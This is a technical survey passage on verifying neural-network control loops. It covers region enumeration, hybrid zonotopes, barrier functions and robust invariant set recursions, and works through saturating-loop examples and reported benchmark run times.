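Grieder and colleagues limit the growth by deleting every polytope that the others already cover. They report that this reduces the complexity significantly, though the number of polytopes may still grow quickly. In a two-dimensional example with two modes and no disturbance, they obtained 346 sets over 23 iterations, in 34 seconds on a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV. Deleting covered polytopes does not help with the saturating loop, where the intervals lie side by side and none covers another, so the program has to merge them.

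### Enumerating the regions

A program must find the network's affine regions before it can compute preimages through them. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching, finds them by moving from each region to its neighbors. It evaluates the network at one point and records the activation pattern, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. Linear programs then remove the redundant inequalities, and each remaining one defines a face shared with a neighboring region. To cross a face, the algorithm resets the neurons whose boundary coincides with it, including any in later layers, and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats this until it has visited every region.

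In the saturating loop, a search starting at x = 0 finds the first neuron on and the second off, in a region with faces x = −1 and x = 1. Crossing x = 1 switches the second neuron on, and crossing x = −1 switches the first off. The search therefore finds all three regions without testing the impossible fourth pattern.

Marching completes one region at a time, so it can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe input. Other exact methods work through the network layer by layer and have no complete region until the last layer. Vincent and Schwager tested marching on networks with five inputs and 300 neurons from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They checked a property of a single network evaluation, not of a closed loop. On two networks that violated the property, marching took 0.01 seconds and the fastest earlier exact method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two that satisfied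 it, marching had to visit every region and took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the earlier method.

The search can skip most regions if the loop map is a homeomorphism (continuous with a continuous inverse). The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the search only has to check neighbors of regions already found to contain part of it. A sufficient condition is that, for each k, the determinant of the top-left k × k block of Aᵢ is nonzero and has the same sign in every region. In one dimension, this means that all slopes have the same sign. The saturating loop, with slopes 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, meets this condition, which is why all its iterates are intervals. The loop with slopes 3 and −3 does not meet it.

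Vincent and Schwager were surprised by how many trained networks passed the test. One modeled a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two states, using two layers of 20 neurons. The model had 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten steps. The shortcut reduced the regions visited to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one minute. With disturbances, subtracting W can split a connected target S by removing a narrow corridor between two large parts. The search then has to start from each part separately.

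In the oscillator example the network models a system without an input, while in Vincent and Schwager's pendulum example it models a plant with a free torque input. For the pendulum, they used the 217 regions and an existing toolbox to compute a control invariant set, not an RPI set. The recursion stopped after 61 steps and ten hours and produced 958 polyhedra in three separate groups.

Vincent and Schwager's largest example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using camera images. One network predicts the image from the state, a second computes the rudder command from the image, and a third predicts the next state. Together they form a single ReLU network for the closed loop. The loop has two states, the distance from the centerline and the heading error, but its network has 93,298 regions, and finding them took 44 hours. Vincent and Schwager then ran the outward recursion from small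 invariant seeds around two stable equilibria. After 51 steps it had produced 13,805 polyhedra, even though they merged polyhedra at every step. None of their invariant-set examples includes a disturbance.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Instead of listing the polytopes, one can encode them together. A zonotope (a sum of line segments) with center c consists of the points c + Gξ, with every entry of ξ between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds a second group of coefficients β, whose entries can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the coefficients:

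{c + Gξ + Hβ : Aξ + Bβ = b}.

Each choice of β gives a polytope, possibly an empty one, so q binary coefficients can represent up to 2^q polytopes.

The encoding suits ReLU because the graph of one neuron over a bounded interval consists of two line segments, and one binary coefficient can encode which segment applies. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, combine these graphs layer by layer into one hybrid zonotope of all pairs (x, u) with u = π(x). Each neuron adds four continuous coefficients, one binary coefficient and three equations.

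In this work, the network is the controller, and the plant is linear and known, x+ = Ax + Bu. To pull a target set T back one step, the method keeps the pairs (x, u) of a state and the network's output at that state for which Ax + Bu lies in T, then drops u. Dropping u only deletes rows of the matrices that describe the set, so this projection requires no extra computation. The whole step has a closed formula, and the size of the description grows linearly with the number of neurons and steps.

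Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a double integrator, whose state is position and velocity and whose input is force. A network with layers of 10 and 5 neurons imitated a model predictive controller. Clipping its output to [−1, 1] required two more ReLUs, which brought the total to 17. The set for five steps back therefore had 5 × 17 = 85 binary coefficients. Computing all five sets took 0.045 seconds. For a ground robot with four states and a controller of the same size, the computation took 0.012 seconds.

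These times cover only writing down the matrices. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty or meets another set requires solving a mixed-integer program, which searches over the binary coefficients. With 85 coefficients, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, although a good solver examines very few. Checking that no initial state could reach the unsafe region within five steps took another 0.64 seconds for the double integrator and 0.75 seconds for the robot. Two earlier methods that enclose the sets in simpler shapes took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds on the double integrator, and both wrongly indicated that the unsafe region could be reached.

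The certificate of Zhang and colleagues covers only a finite number of steps. Their formula applies to the recursion on unsafe states if the target is the complement of X, cut off at some large box. A disturbance set W is easy to include if it is a zonotope, because adding −W only appends more segments. Zhang and colleagues remark that their method is compatible with bounded modeling errors and noise, but their examples include neither. The stopping test is harder because it requires checking whether one hybrid zonotope contains another, and a point of the inner set may lie in any of the exponentially many polytopes of the outer one.

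In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) extend the approach to recurrent networks, which keep an internal memory between steps. They compute the set of all pairs of an initial state and the state at step t, and obtain both the forward and backward reachable sets from it. In their example, a recurrent network with 4 memory units models two carts connected by springs and dampers, a system with four states, and another recurrent network with 8 units is the controller. The analysis covers time steps 1 to 5.

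Zhang and Xu also reduce the number of binary coefficients. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary coefficient, and in the cart example only nine neuron activations over the whole horizon needed one. If the user limits the number of coefficients further, the method replaces some of the two-segment ReLU graphs with the triangles that enclose them, starting with the smallest triangles by area. The sets are exact with a limit of nine and too large with a limit of two. This error is harmless when the target is the unsafe set, because it can only remove safe states, but it would admit unsafe states if the target were the safe set.

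An RPI set for this loop also has to include the 12 memory units as state variables. Zhang and Xu start every trajectory with the memory at zero, but it is generally nonzero after one step. Two carts with the same positions and velocities but different memory can then behave differently, so a set of cart states alone cannot, in general, satisfy the one-step condition.

### Checking only the boundary

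In continuous time, the closed loop is a differential equation ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. A trajectory can't leave a set without crossing its boundary, so only the boundary needs to be checked. By Nagumo's theorem, a closed set is invariant exactly when f points inward or along the boundary at every boundary point.

In *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) apply the theorem to linear plants with ReLU network controllers. The regions cut each face of a polytope S into pieces on which f is affine. If n is the outward normal of the face, then n · f(x) is also affine on each piece, so it is at most zero on the whole piece if it is at most zero at the corners. Checking these finitely many corners is therefore necessary and sufficient. The safe set may also have polytopic holes for obstacles, where the inequality is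 reversed.

The method skips every region that does not touch the boundary. Jouret and colleagues split the state space layer by layer, so they can discard such a region before later layers divide it further. They consider no disturbance, but the method could handle a disturbance w in W by requiring n · f(x) plus the largest value of n · w over W to be at most zero.

In discrete time, the state can jump over the boundary. The loop with slopes 3 and −3 moves both endpoints of [0, 1] to 0, which is in the interval, but it moves 0.5 to 1.5, which is outside. If S is a convex polytope, checking corners is still enough, but the check has to include the corners of every region inside S, not just those on the boundary of S.

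Jouret and colleagues test a set that the user supplies. They do not search for one or enlarge it.

### Growing a certified set with barrier functions

A barrier function is a function h that is nonnegative exactly on the set to be certified. Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), in *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, search for a continuous h that is affine on each cell of a partition, with h(x) = pᵢ · x + qᵢ on cell i. They start with the regions of the loop as cells and require

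ḣ(x) ≥ −αh(x)

for some α > 0, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes along a trajectory. On the boundary h is zero, so ḣ cannot be negative there and no trajectory can leave.

If ẋ = Aᵢx + aᵢ on cell i, the condition becomes

pᵢ · (Aᵢx + aᵢ) + α(pᵢ · x + qᵢ) ≥ 0.

This expression is affine in x, so checking the corners of each cell is enough. For a fixed α, it is also linear in the unknowns pᵢ and qᵢ, so a linear program can find them. The program makes h negative on the edge of the domain and tries to make it positive at as many interior corners as possible. If the program finds no valid function, the method splits the cells that caused the failure and solves the program again.

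The choice of domain matters because the condition must also hold outside the certified set, where h is negative and must therefore increase along trajectories. The equation ẋ = 0.5x − sat(x) has the same equilibria as the saturating loop without disturbance, at −2, 0 and 2. On the domain [−3, 3], no such barrier function exists, however finely one splits the cells. At the equilibrium 2, ḣ is zero, so h cannot be negative there. But h is negative at 3, so it must fall below zero between 2 and 3. Trajectories move to the right there, so h decreases along them while negative, which violates the condition. On the smaller domain [−1.9, 1.9], the function min(0.5, 1.5 − |x|) satisfies the condition with α = 0.1 and certifies [−1.5, 1.5].

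Although Samanipour and Poonawala state otherwise, the linear program need not find the largest invariant set available with the current cells, because many solutions can have the same optimal objective value. Take ẋ = −x on [−1, 1] with cells [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and let α = 0.5. If h is −1 at both ends, it can be 1 or 9 at the origin. Both functions meet all the constraints with an objective value of zero, but the first certifies [−0.5, 0.5] and the second [−0.9, 0.9].

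In *SEROAISE*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2025) enlarge a certified set step by step. They look for boundary points where h is strictly increasing, so trajectories enter the set. They prove that one can add a small simplex (a triangle in two dimensions) outside each such point and still have an invariant set. The next linear program must keep all interior corners inside the set and move these boundary points into its interior. If it fails, the method splits cells and tries again. Every set it finds is certified and contains the previous one, so the user can stop at any time, as in the outward recursion. In the example on [−1.9, 1.9], h increases at a rate of 0.25 at the endpoint 1.5, so the set can grow there.

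The value of α also affects the result. A large α lets h fall quickly inside the set, while a small α makes the condition easier to satisfy outside it. Samanipour and Poonawala (2025), in *Replacing K∞ Function with Leaky ReLU in Barrier Function Design*, therefore use a larger value where h is positive and a smaller one where it is negative. They prove that two constants are enough for any bounded h that satisfies the condition with αh replaced by a suitable increasing function of h. The 2024 method tried several values of α and kept only the largest certified set. The 2025 paper instead uses the union of all the certified sets, which is also invariant and has the maximum of their barrier functions as a barrier function.

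In the neural examples of the 2024 paper and *SEROAISE*, the network models the whole closed loop. In the path-following example, the original controller is a neural network, but Samanipour and Poonawala fit a separate network with 15 neurons to the combined behavior of vehicle and controller, and analyze that network instead. They consider no disturbance. For a polytopic W, one could add a disturbance by repeating each corner condition for every corner of W, which keeps the problem linear.

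### Sizes and run times

| Method and example | What the network represents | States | Network size | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marching, oscillator | Plant without input | 2 | 40 neurons | 10 steps, 2,735 regions visited | 1 min |
| Marching, pendulum | Plant with free input | 2 | 217 regions | 61 steps, 958 polyhedra | 10 h |
| Marching, taxiing aircraft | Whole loop | 2 | 93,298 regions | List of all regions | 44 h |
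| Hybrid zonotope, double integrator | Controller | 2 | 15 neurons | 5 steps | 0.7 s |
| Hybrid zonotope, robot | Controller | 4 | 15 neurons | 5 steps | 0.8 s |
| Hybrid zonotope, carts | Plant and controller | 4 | 12 memory units | Time steps 1 to 5 | Not given |
| Barrier function 2024, pendulum | Whole loop | 2 | 8 neurons | 680 cells | 10 s |
| Barrier function 2025, path following | Whole loop | 2 | 15 neurons | 162 cells | 26 s |
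| Barrier function 2025, pendulum | Whole loop | 2 | 35 neurons | 2,922 cells | 157 s |
| Barrier function 2025, cart-pole | Whole loop | 4 | 15 neurons | 45,896 cells | 70 min |

The times come from different computers and different tasks. The hybrid zonotope times include the safety check but cover only five steps, while the barrier functions certify safety for all time. The 2025 barrier function times also include a search for a Lyapunov function.

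For barrier functions, the number of states matters more than the number of neurons. The path-following and cart-pole networks both have 15 neurons, but the final number of cells was 162 for path following, which has two states, and 45,896 for the cart-pole, which has four. The 2024 method shows the same pattern for two model predictive controllers, which are PWA but not neural. It needed 136 cells and 1.2 seconds with two states, and 17,689 cells and 48 minutes with four.

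When a network models the plant or the whole loop, the certificate applies to that model. Extending it to the real system requires a bound on the model's error, and the disturbance set W must include that error. This requires the robust version of each method, even if no other disturbance acts on the loop.

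## Forward accumulation when the controller is a neural network

For a linear loop, the minimal RPI set is the sum W + AW + A²W + …, which collects the effects of all past disturbances. With a neural controller, the corresponding recursion is

F₀ = {x₀}, Fₖ₊₁ = f(Fₖ) + W,

where x₀ is a starting state that the user chooses. Fₖ is the set of states the loop can reach from x₀ in exactly k steps.

For a ReLU controller on an affine plant, a program can compute each step exactly. It cuts Fₖ along the region boundaries, applies each region's affine map to the piece inside it, and adds W to every piece. Adding W piece by piece gives the same set as adding it to the whole union, so the forward recursion avoids the difficulty of shrinking a union of polytopes. The pieces can still multiply, as they do in the backward recursion.

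### Superposition and rescaling both fail

In a linear loop, the recursion unrolls into a sum because A(x + y) = Ax + Ay. A PWA map does not have this property. In the saturating loop, for example, f(1) + f(1) = 1, but f(1 + 1) = 2.

One can still write down the series W + f(W) + f(f(W)) + …, but the result may be badly wrong. Suppose the disturbance in the saturating loop can be as large as 0.6. The terms of the series have half-widths 0.6, 0.3, 0.15, …, which add up to 1.2. The true sets Fₖ, starting from zero, have half-widths 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, 1.175, 1.363 and 1.644, pass 3 at step 9 and grow without bound. The series is correct only for the first three steps, because by then the state can exceed 1, where the controller's force is at its cap.

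The (α, s) construction, which inflates a truncated sum by 1/(1 − α), also fails on this example. Since f(W) = 0.5W, the condition appears to hold with s = 1 and α = 0.5, and the formula gives [−1.2, 1.2]. But the loop can move from 1.2 to 1.4, so this interval is not invariant. The proof for linear loops relies on scaling as well as superposition, and f does not scale either, since f(2) = 2 but 2f(1) = 1.

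The two-equilibrium loop, x+ = 0.5x + sat(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, has bounded RPI sets, but the construction cannot start. Near zero, f stretches every interval by a factor of 1.5, so applying f repeatedly never maps W into a smaller copy of itself.

### More than one smallest set

For x ≥ 1, the two-equilibrium loop is x+ = 0.5x + 1 + w. Disturbances accumulate to a half-width of 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 around the equilibrium at 2, so [1.8, 2.2] is a minimal RPI set. By symmetry, [−2.2, −1.8] is another. The two sets are disjoint, so no RPI set lies inside all the others.

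Accumulation from the origin finds neither of the two smaller RPI sets. The half-widths are 0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.813, 1.319 and 1.759, and tend to 2.2. The limit [−2.2, 2.2] is the smallest closed RPI set that contains the origin, but it isn't minimal, because it contains both smaller sets.

Nonlinear loops usually have more than one minimal RPI set. Lamb, Rasmussen and Rodrigues (2011), in *Topological bifurcations of minimal invariant sets for set-valued dynamical systems*, study continuous maps with bounded noise and describe minimal sets as "typically non-unique", but pairwise disjoint and, on a bounded state space, finite in number. They are disjoint because the intersection of two RPI sets is RPI, so two different minimal sets that overlapped would contain a smaller RPI set. They are finite in number because a minimal set that contains x also contains f(x) + W, a full copy of the disturbance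 set. On [−3, 3], each minimal set contains an interval of length 0.2, so there can be at most 30, and the two-equilibrium loop has two.

Lamb and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the minimal set is unique if f is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. The saturating loop is not a contraction, since its slope is 1.5 beyond ±1, but a weaker condition is enough:

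Let W contain zero and let X be closed and bounded. Suppose the maximal RPI set in X is nonempty and the undisturbed loop converges to the same equilibrium x̄ from every state in that set. Then X contains exactly one minimal RPI set, and accumulation from x̄ fills it.

With zero disturbance, any trajectory that starts in a nonempty closed RPI set inside X converges to x̄ without leaving the set. The set therefore contains x̄ and every state that the loop can reach from x̄. When f is continuous, the closure of these reachable states is itself RPI, so it is the smallest such set. In the saturating loop, every RPI set inside [−3, 3] lies in [−1.6, 1.6], where the undisturbed loop converges to zero, so the only minimal set is [−0.4, 0.4].

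A minimal set of a neural loop can also consist of separate pieces, whereas a linear loop with convex W always has a convex minimal set. Reversing the sign of the two-equilibrium loop gives x+ = −0.5x − sat(x) + w. This loop maps [1.8, 2.2] to [−2.2, −1.8] and back, so neither interval is RPI alone, but their union is a minimal set.

### When the linear answer is still correct

Near a stable equilibrium, the linear theory may give a minimal RPI set of the whole neural loop. Let x̄ be an equilibrium of the undisturbed loop that lies in a closed region P where f is affine with a stable matrix A. Let R∞ be the minimal RPI set of the linear loop z+ = Az + w, where z = x − x̄.

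If x̄ + R∞ lies inside P, it is a minimal RPI set of the whole loop.

For the proof, let S = x̄ + R∞. Since S lies in P, the neural loop coincides with the linear loop on S, so f(S) + W = x̄ + AR∞ + W = S, and S is RPI. Now let T be a nonempty closed RPI set inside S. T also lies in P, so T − x̄ is RPI for the linear loop. Every nonempty closed RPI set of a stable linear loop contains R∞, so T − x̄ contains R∞. Therefore T contains S, and T = S.

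In the saturating loop, P = [−1, 1] and R∞ = [−0.4, 0.4], so the condition holds. In the two-equilibrium loop, it holds separately for the regions x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1.

Checking the condition requires only one region of the network. A program evaluates the network at x̄ and reads off the activation pattern, which determines A and the inequalities that define P. For an inequality n · x ≤ b, it then checks that

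n · x̄ + h(W) + h(AW) + h(A²W) + … ≤ b,

where h is the largest value of n · z over a set. An outer approximation of R∞ that fits inside P also suffices.

The condition becomes harder to meet as networks grow, because more neurons usually mean smaller regions. Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft example has 93,298 regions for only two states, so even a small disturbance could push the state out of the region around an equilibrium. The result also does not show which trajectories reach the minimal set, or whether other minimal sets exist.

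### Iterating up from a point and down from an invariant set

If x₀ is an equilibrium and W contains zero, then F₀ ⊆ F₁. Applying f and then adding W preserves this inclusion, so Fₖ ⊆ Fₖ₊₁ for every k. As with a truncated sum in the linear case, Fₖ is RPI only if Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ.

This upward iteration sometimes stops. For example, the plant x+ = x + u + w with the controller u = −sat(x) gives x+ = w for every state between −1 and 1. With |w| ≤ 0.2, the first and second iterates are both [−0.2, 0.2]. In most loops, however, the iteration never stops, just as the linear sum almost never ends.

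The same recursion behaves better when it starts from a known RPI set S₀:

Sₖ₊₁ = f(Sₖ) + W.

As in a linear loop, each iterate then lies inside the previous one and is RPI, because applying one more step to both sides of S₁ ⊆ S₀ preserves the inclusion. Every iterate is therefore a valid certificate, and every trajectory that starts in S₀ stays in Sₖ from step k onward.

In the saturating loop, [−1.5, 1.5] is a suitable start. The half-widths in the two directions are:

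| Step k | Upward from zero | Downward from [−1.5, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.263 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.094 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.841 |
| 6 | 0.394 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.3996 | 0.414 |

The downward sets shrink slowly at first because 1.5 is close to the unstable equilibrium at 1.6. Once they are inside [−1, 1], their distance from 0.4 halves at every step. Together the columns bound the minimal set from both sides.

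If the backward recursion starts from an invariant set, it also gives a certificate at every step, but its iterates grow, as *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-time Linear Systems* (2022) notes for linear systems with a free input. The forward and backward recursions both give these certificates because they are monotone.

However, the downward limit need not be minimal. Starting from [−3, 3], the two-equilibrium loop gives intervals with half-widths 2.6, 2.4, 2.3 and so on, which converge to [−2.2, 2.2]. This limit contains both minimal sets. For the saturating loop, the maximal set [−1.6, 1.6] does not shrink because the state 1.6 can stay where it is, but starting from [−1.59, 1.59] leads to [−0.4, 0.4].

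If S₀ is closed and bounded and f is continuous, the downward iteration converges to the largest set T inside S₀ with f(T) + W = T, because any such T stays inside every iterate and the limit is itself such a set. A stable linear loop has only one nonempty closed and bounded set with this property, so the largest is also the smallest. A neural loop can have several, so the limit may not be the smallest.

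### Replacing each step by a larger polytope

The downward argument uses only monotonicity, so it still works if a program replaces each exact set with a larger, simpler one. The replacement must also be monotone, meaning that a smaller input set never gives a larger output set, and the first replacement must fit inside S₀.

Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2024), in *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers*, use this to analyze PWA plants without disturbance. Their controllers are maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several affine functions (ReLU is the case max(z, 0)). The user fixes a list of face directions. For each direction n, a mixed-integer program finds the largest value of n · f(x) over the current polytope. Its binary variables select the plant's region and the active piece of each neuron, so it does not have to list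 the network's regions. The resulting values define a polytope that contains the exact set of successors and touches it in every chosen direction.

Enclosing the set after each step is somewhat less accurate than optimizing over all k steps at once and enclosing only the final set, but it preserves the invariance certificate. Teichrib and Schulze Darup point out that an enclosure of only the final set may not be invariant, even if the initial set is. Optimizing over all the steps at once also takes more computation, because the program must contain a copy of the network for every step.

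The initial invariant set also comes from a forward iteration, which starts from X. Each step encloses the successors of the current set in a polytope and intersects that polytope with X to get the next set. The iteration stops when the current set contains all of its successors. If it stops, the final set is invariant and safe, but it need not be the maximal set, unlike the limit of the backward recursion.

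The test for whether the downward iteration is close enough to its limit starts by shrinking the current set S by a factor of 1 + ε. If the enclosure of one step from the shrunken set contains the shrunken set, further steps can only enlarge it. The limit then contains S/(1 + ε), so S exceeds the limit by at most a factor of 1 + ε. In the saturating loop with ε = 0.01, the iteration from [−1.5, 1.5] passes this test at step 12, with a half-width of 0.4034. The test can fail even when the iteration has already reached its limit. From [−1.6, 1.6], the set never changes, but every slightly smaller interval shrinks, so the test never succeeds.

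Their case study has two states, four plant regions and an input between −1 and 1. A network with three layers of three neurons imitated a model predictive controller, using data from 1,000 random states. The iterations produced these boxes:

| Set | First state | Second state | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set X | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | |
| Large invariant set | −7.15 to 8.76 | −10 to 8.37 | 1 |
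| Small invariant set, ε = 0.001 | −0.25 to 0.32 | −0.33 to 0.27 | 81 |

The large set covers 73% of the safe set. From any state in it, the closed-loop system stays safe and reaches the small box within 81 steps. The large set isn't maximal, since Teichrib and Schulze Darup show a trajectory that starts outside it and still meets all constraints.

The small box does not shrink to a point, even though the model has no disturbance. Either the loop keeps moving within the box, or the error from enclosing sets in boxes stops the shrinkage, and the size of the final box is not enough to tell which. Teichrib and Schulze Darup replace the network near the origin with a stabilizing PWA controller to obtain convergence to the origin, but this changes the loop.

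To handle a disturbance, the method only has to move each face outward by the largest value of n · w over W. The proof of invariance stays the same. Teichrib and Schulze Darup justify their approximation by calling the exact maximal set intractable even for small networks. Vincent and Schwager's exact computations show that this claim is too strong for systems with two states, but the number of regions does limit exact methods in higher dimensions.

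### Nested boxes from one trajectory

In continuous time, the counterpart of the downward iteration is a single trajectory of a larger system. For a loop with n states, Harapanahalli and colleagues describe a box by its lower corner a and upper corner b, which together have 2n coordinates. For all disturbances, they compute a lower bound on the velocity ẋᵢ over the lower face xᵢ = aᵢ and an upper bound over the upper face xᵢ = bᵢ.

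If every lower-face bound is at least zero and every upper-face bound is at most zero, no trajectory can leave the box. This test uses 2n bounds and no boundary samples. If the bounds are the tightest possible, the condition is also necessary for invariance.

The embedding system moves each face at the speed given by its bound. It has 2n states and no disturbance, because the bounds already account for the worst case. If the first box passes the test, all later boxes on the trajectory also pass, and each lies inside the previous one. They converge to a box that attracts every trajectory of the original loop that starts in the first box. Running the embedding system backward in time gives larger invariant boxes as long as the test succeeds.

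The equation ẋ = 0.5x − sat(x) + w with |w| ≤ 0.2 shows how this works. For the interval [−h, h], the embedding system moves the upper endpoint at the rate

ḣ = 0.2 − 0.5h if h ≤ 1, and ḣ = 0.5h − 0.8 if h ≥ 1.

Starting from a half-width of h = 1.5, the interval shrinks toward h = 0.4 when run forward in time and grows toward h = 1.6 when run backward. These limits are the half-widths of the minimal and maximal sets, respectively, of the discrete-time saturating loop, whose one-step change x+ − x has the same formula as ẋ.

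With more states, the bounds must account for how the controller counteracts the plant. In the middle region of the saturating loop, bounding 1.5x and −x separately over [−h, h] gives ±2.5h for the sum, although the sum is 0.5x and stays within ±0.5h. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore use the network verifier CROWN to bound the network between two affine functions with the same slope, Cx + d₁ and Cx + d₂. They combine C with the plant's derivatives before bounding anything, which preserves the cancellation.

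Boxes aligned with the state variables still fail for many machines. If one state is a position and another its velocity, a box around the origin has a corner where both are positive. From there the position increases whatever force the controller applies, so the state leaves the box. A linear change of coordinates can solve this by turning boxes into parallelotopes. Harapanahalli and colleagues choose the coordinates by linearizing the closed loop at its equilibrium.

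The method was tested on two vehicles moving in a plane, with eight states in total. A ReLU network with two layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and a conventional controller makes the follower track it. The disturbance changes each acceleration by up to 0.005. Verifying the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and computing a nested family of 93 took 40.28 seconds.

The first parallelotope keeps the leader within 0.06 of its equilibrium in each coordinate, and the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 away, so the certificate covers behavior near the target but not the path around the obstacles. Because the computation simulates the embedding system in finite time steps, the face test on each set is a safer certificate than the theorem, which is about exact trajectories.

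*Computing Robust Forward Invariant Sets of Multidimensional Non-linear Systems via Geometric Deformation* (Ameen, Mukhopadhyay and Qaddoumi, 2021) divides the boundary of a polytope into simplices (triangles, for a three-dimensional polytope) and moves the vertices until an invariance condition holds at a finite list of test points, so the set's shape is not fixed in advance. The algorithm produces sequences of polytopes that range in size between the minimal and maximal RPI sets. It requires only that the system be Lipschitz continuous with a bounded additive disturbance, so it covers linear plants with ReLU controllers. The paper's examples have only two or three states.

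### Training a controller for a chosen set

The face test takes little enough computation to run during training. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, choose a polytope first and then train a network that makes it invariant. The training loss includes a penalty for every face whose bound has the wrong sign. Training can stop once all the signs are right, since they certify that the polytope is invariant under the trained network.

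They also allow the polytope to have more pairs of faces than there are states, by treating it as a slice of a box in a higher-dimensional space. For example, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, the constraints |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 define a hexagon. The third constraint removes the corner where both are positive, so the velocity is never positive at x₁ = 1. The controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂ makes this hexagon invariant.

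On a model of a Segway with three states and 2% uncertainty in each parameter, preparing the program took 139 seconds and training took 11.4 seconds. FI-ODE, an earlier method that samples the boundary of a Lyapunov function's level set, took 2,758 seconds, but its certified set had a volume of 0.158, about a hundred times the polytope's 0.00152. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect its set is larger because FI-ODE can shape it during training, while their polytope is fixed.

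The method scales much better with the number of states. For a line of vehicles that share one network, setup and training took 43 seconds with 8 states and about 25 minutes with 56. However, training requires changing the network's weights, so a regulator who receives a finished network can use the test but can't train with the loss.

### How much disturbance a loop can tolerate

Let d be the disturbance bound in the saturating loop, with X = [−3, 3]. The minimal set ends where 0.5x + d = x, and the maximal set ends where 1.5x − 1 + d = x. Their half-widths are therefore

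2d and 2 − 2d.

As d increases, the minimal set grows and the maximal set shrinks until both equal [−1, 1] at d = 0.5. For larger d, no bounded RPI set exists. To see this, let s be the state farthest from zero in a closed and bounded RPI set. The loop is symmetric, so we can assume s ≥ 0. No successor of s can exceed s, so f(s) + d ≤ s. Therefore d is at most s − f(s) = sat(s) − 0.5s, which is at most 0.5 for every s ≥ 0.

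The linear model of the middle region overstates the disturbances that the loop can tolerate. By the nonemptiness theorem, which Wang and Axehill extend to varying matrices, a linear loop has a safe RPI set as long as its minimal set fits in X. For x+ = 0.5x + w and X = [−3, 3], this condition allows disturbances up to 1.5, three times what the saturating loop can tolerate.

Simulation may also miss the threshold. With d = 0.501, a state starting at zero can leave [−3, 3], but this takes at least 26 steps, so an exact verifier with a horizon of 25 would accept the origin.

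The two-equilibrium loop has the same threshold, d = 0.5. Up to that value, its minimal sets are [2 − 2d, 2 + 2d] and the mirror image, which at d = 0.5 are [1, 3] and [−3, −1]. For any larger d, the disturbance can carry the state from either side to the other, and the only minimal set is [−2 − 2d, 2 + 2d]. An arbitrarily small increase in d above 0.5 therefore adds the whole gap between −1 and 1. If the states in that gap are unsafe, the loop no longer has a safe invariant set.

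Such jumps happen whenever the structure of the minimal sets changes. Lamb and colleagues prove that a minimal set then either suddenly becomes larger or disappears. At the change, it touches its dual set, which is roughly the set of states from which the disturbance can keep the loop from settling in the minimal set. In the saturating loop, the dual set is |x| ≥ 2 − 2d, and it touches the minimal set [−2d, 2d] at d = 0.5.

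Kuehn, Malavolta and Rasmussen (2018), in *Early-warning signals for bifurcations in random dynamical systems with bounded noise*, give a smooth analogue of the two-equilibrium loop, with an arctangent in place of sat. They keep the noise fixed and weaken the arctangent term until the two minimal sets merge. At this threshold, the slope of the map at the edge of a minimal set reaches 1. They propose estimating this slope from recorded trajectories as an early warning.

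This warning can fail for a ReLU loop, because the theory behind it assumes a continuously differentiable map. In both running examples, the slope at the edge of the minimal set stays at 0.5 for every d below 0.5, but the slope just beyond the kink is 1.5. The distance from the minimal set to the edge of its affine region is a better indicator here, since it equals 1 − 2d and falls steadily to zero as d rises to 0.5.

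Much less is known in higher dimensions. *Persistence of Minimal Invariant Sets for Certain Set-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2023) studies when minimal sets persist under small changes to the system, but only for sets with smooth boundaries, whereas minimal sets often have corners when the controller is a ReLU network and W is polytopic.

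## Enclosing the neural loop in a linear difference inclusion

Much of the linear theory applies to a neural loop if we treat its changing slope as a second disturbance. Suppose the undisturbed loop has an equilibrium at zero, so f(0) = 0 (if the equilibrium is elsewhere, we can shift the coordinates). On a bounded set D, write

f(x) = A(x)x, with A(x) in 𝒜 for every x in D,

where 𝒜 is a known family of matrices. The linear difference inclusion is the model

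x+ = Ax + w, with any A in 𝒜 and any w in W at every step.

The state determines the matrix in the true loop, but the matrix varies freely in the inclusion. The inclusion therefore has every trajectory that the loop has in D, and usually many more.

### Why the sets carry over

Let S be an RPI set of the inclusion that lies inside both D and X. For any x in S and w in W, the next state of the loop is A(x)x + w. Since x is in D, A(x) belongs to 𝒜, so this is also a possible next state of the inclusion and must lie in S. S is therefore RPI for the true loop, and the inclusion's maximal RPI set inside D and X is an inner approximation of M.

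S must lie inside D because the family describes the loop only there. For example, the saturating loop has the single gain 0.5 on [−1, 1], and applying that gain outside this interval wrongly gave [−1.2, 1.2] as invariant for |w| ≤ 0.6.

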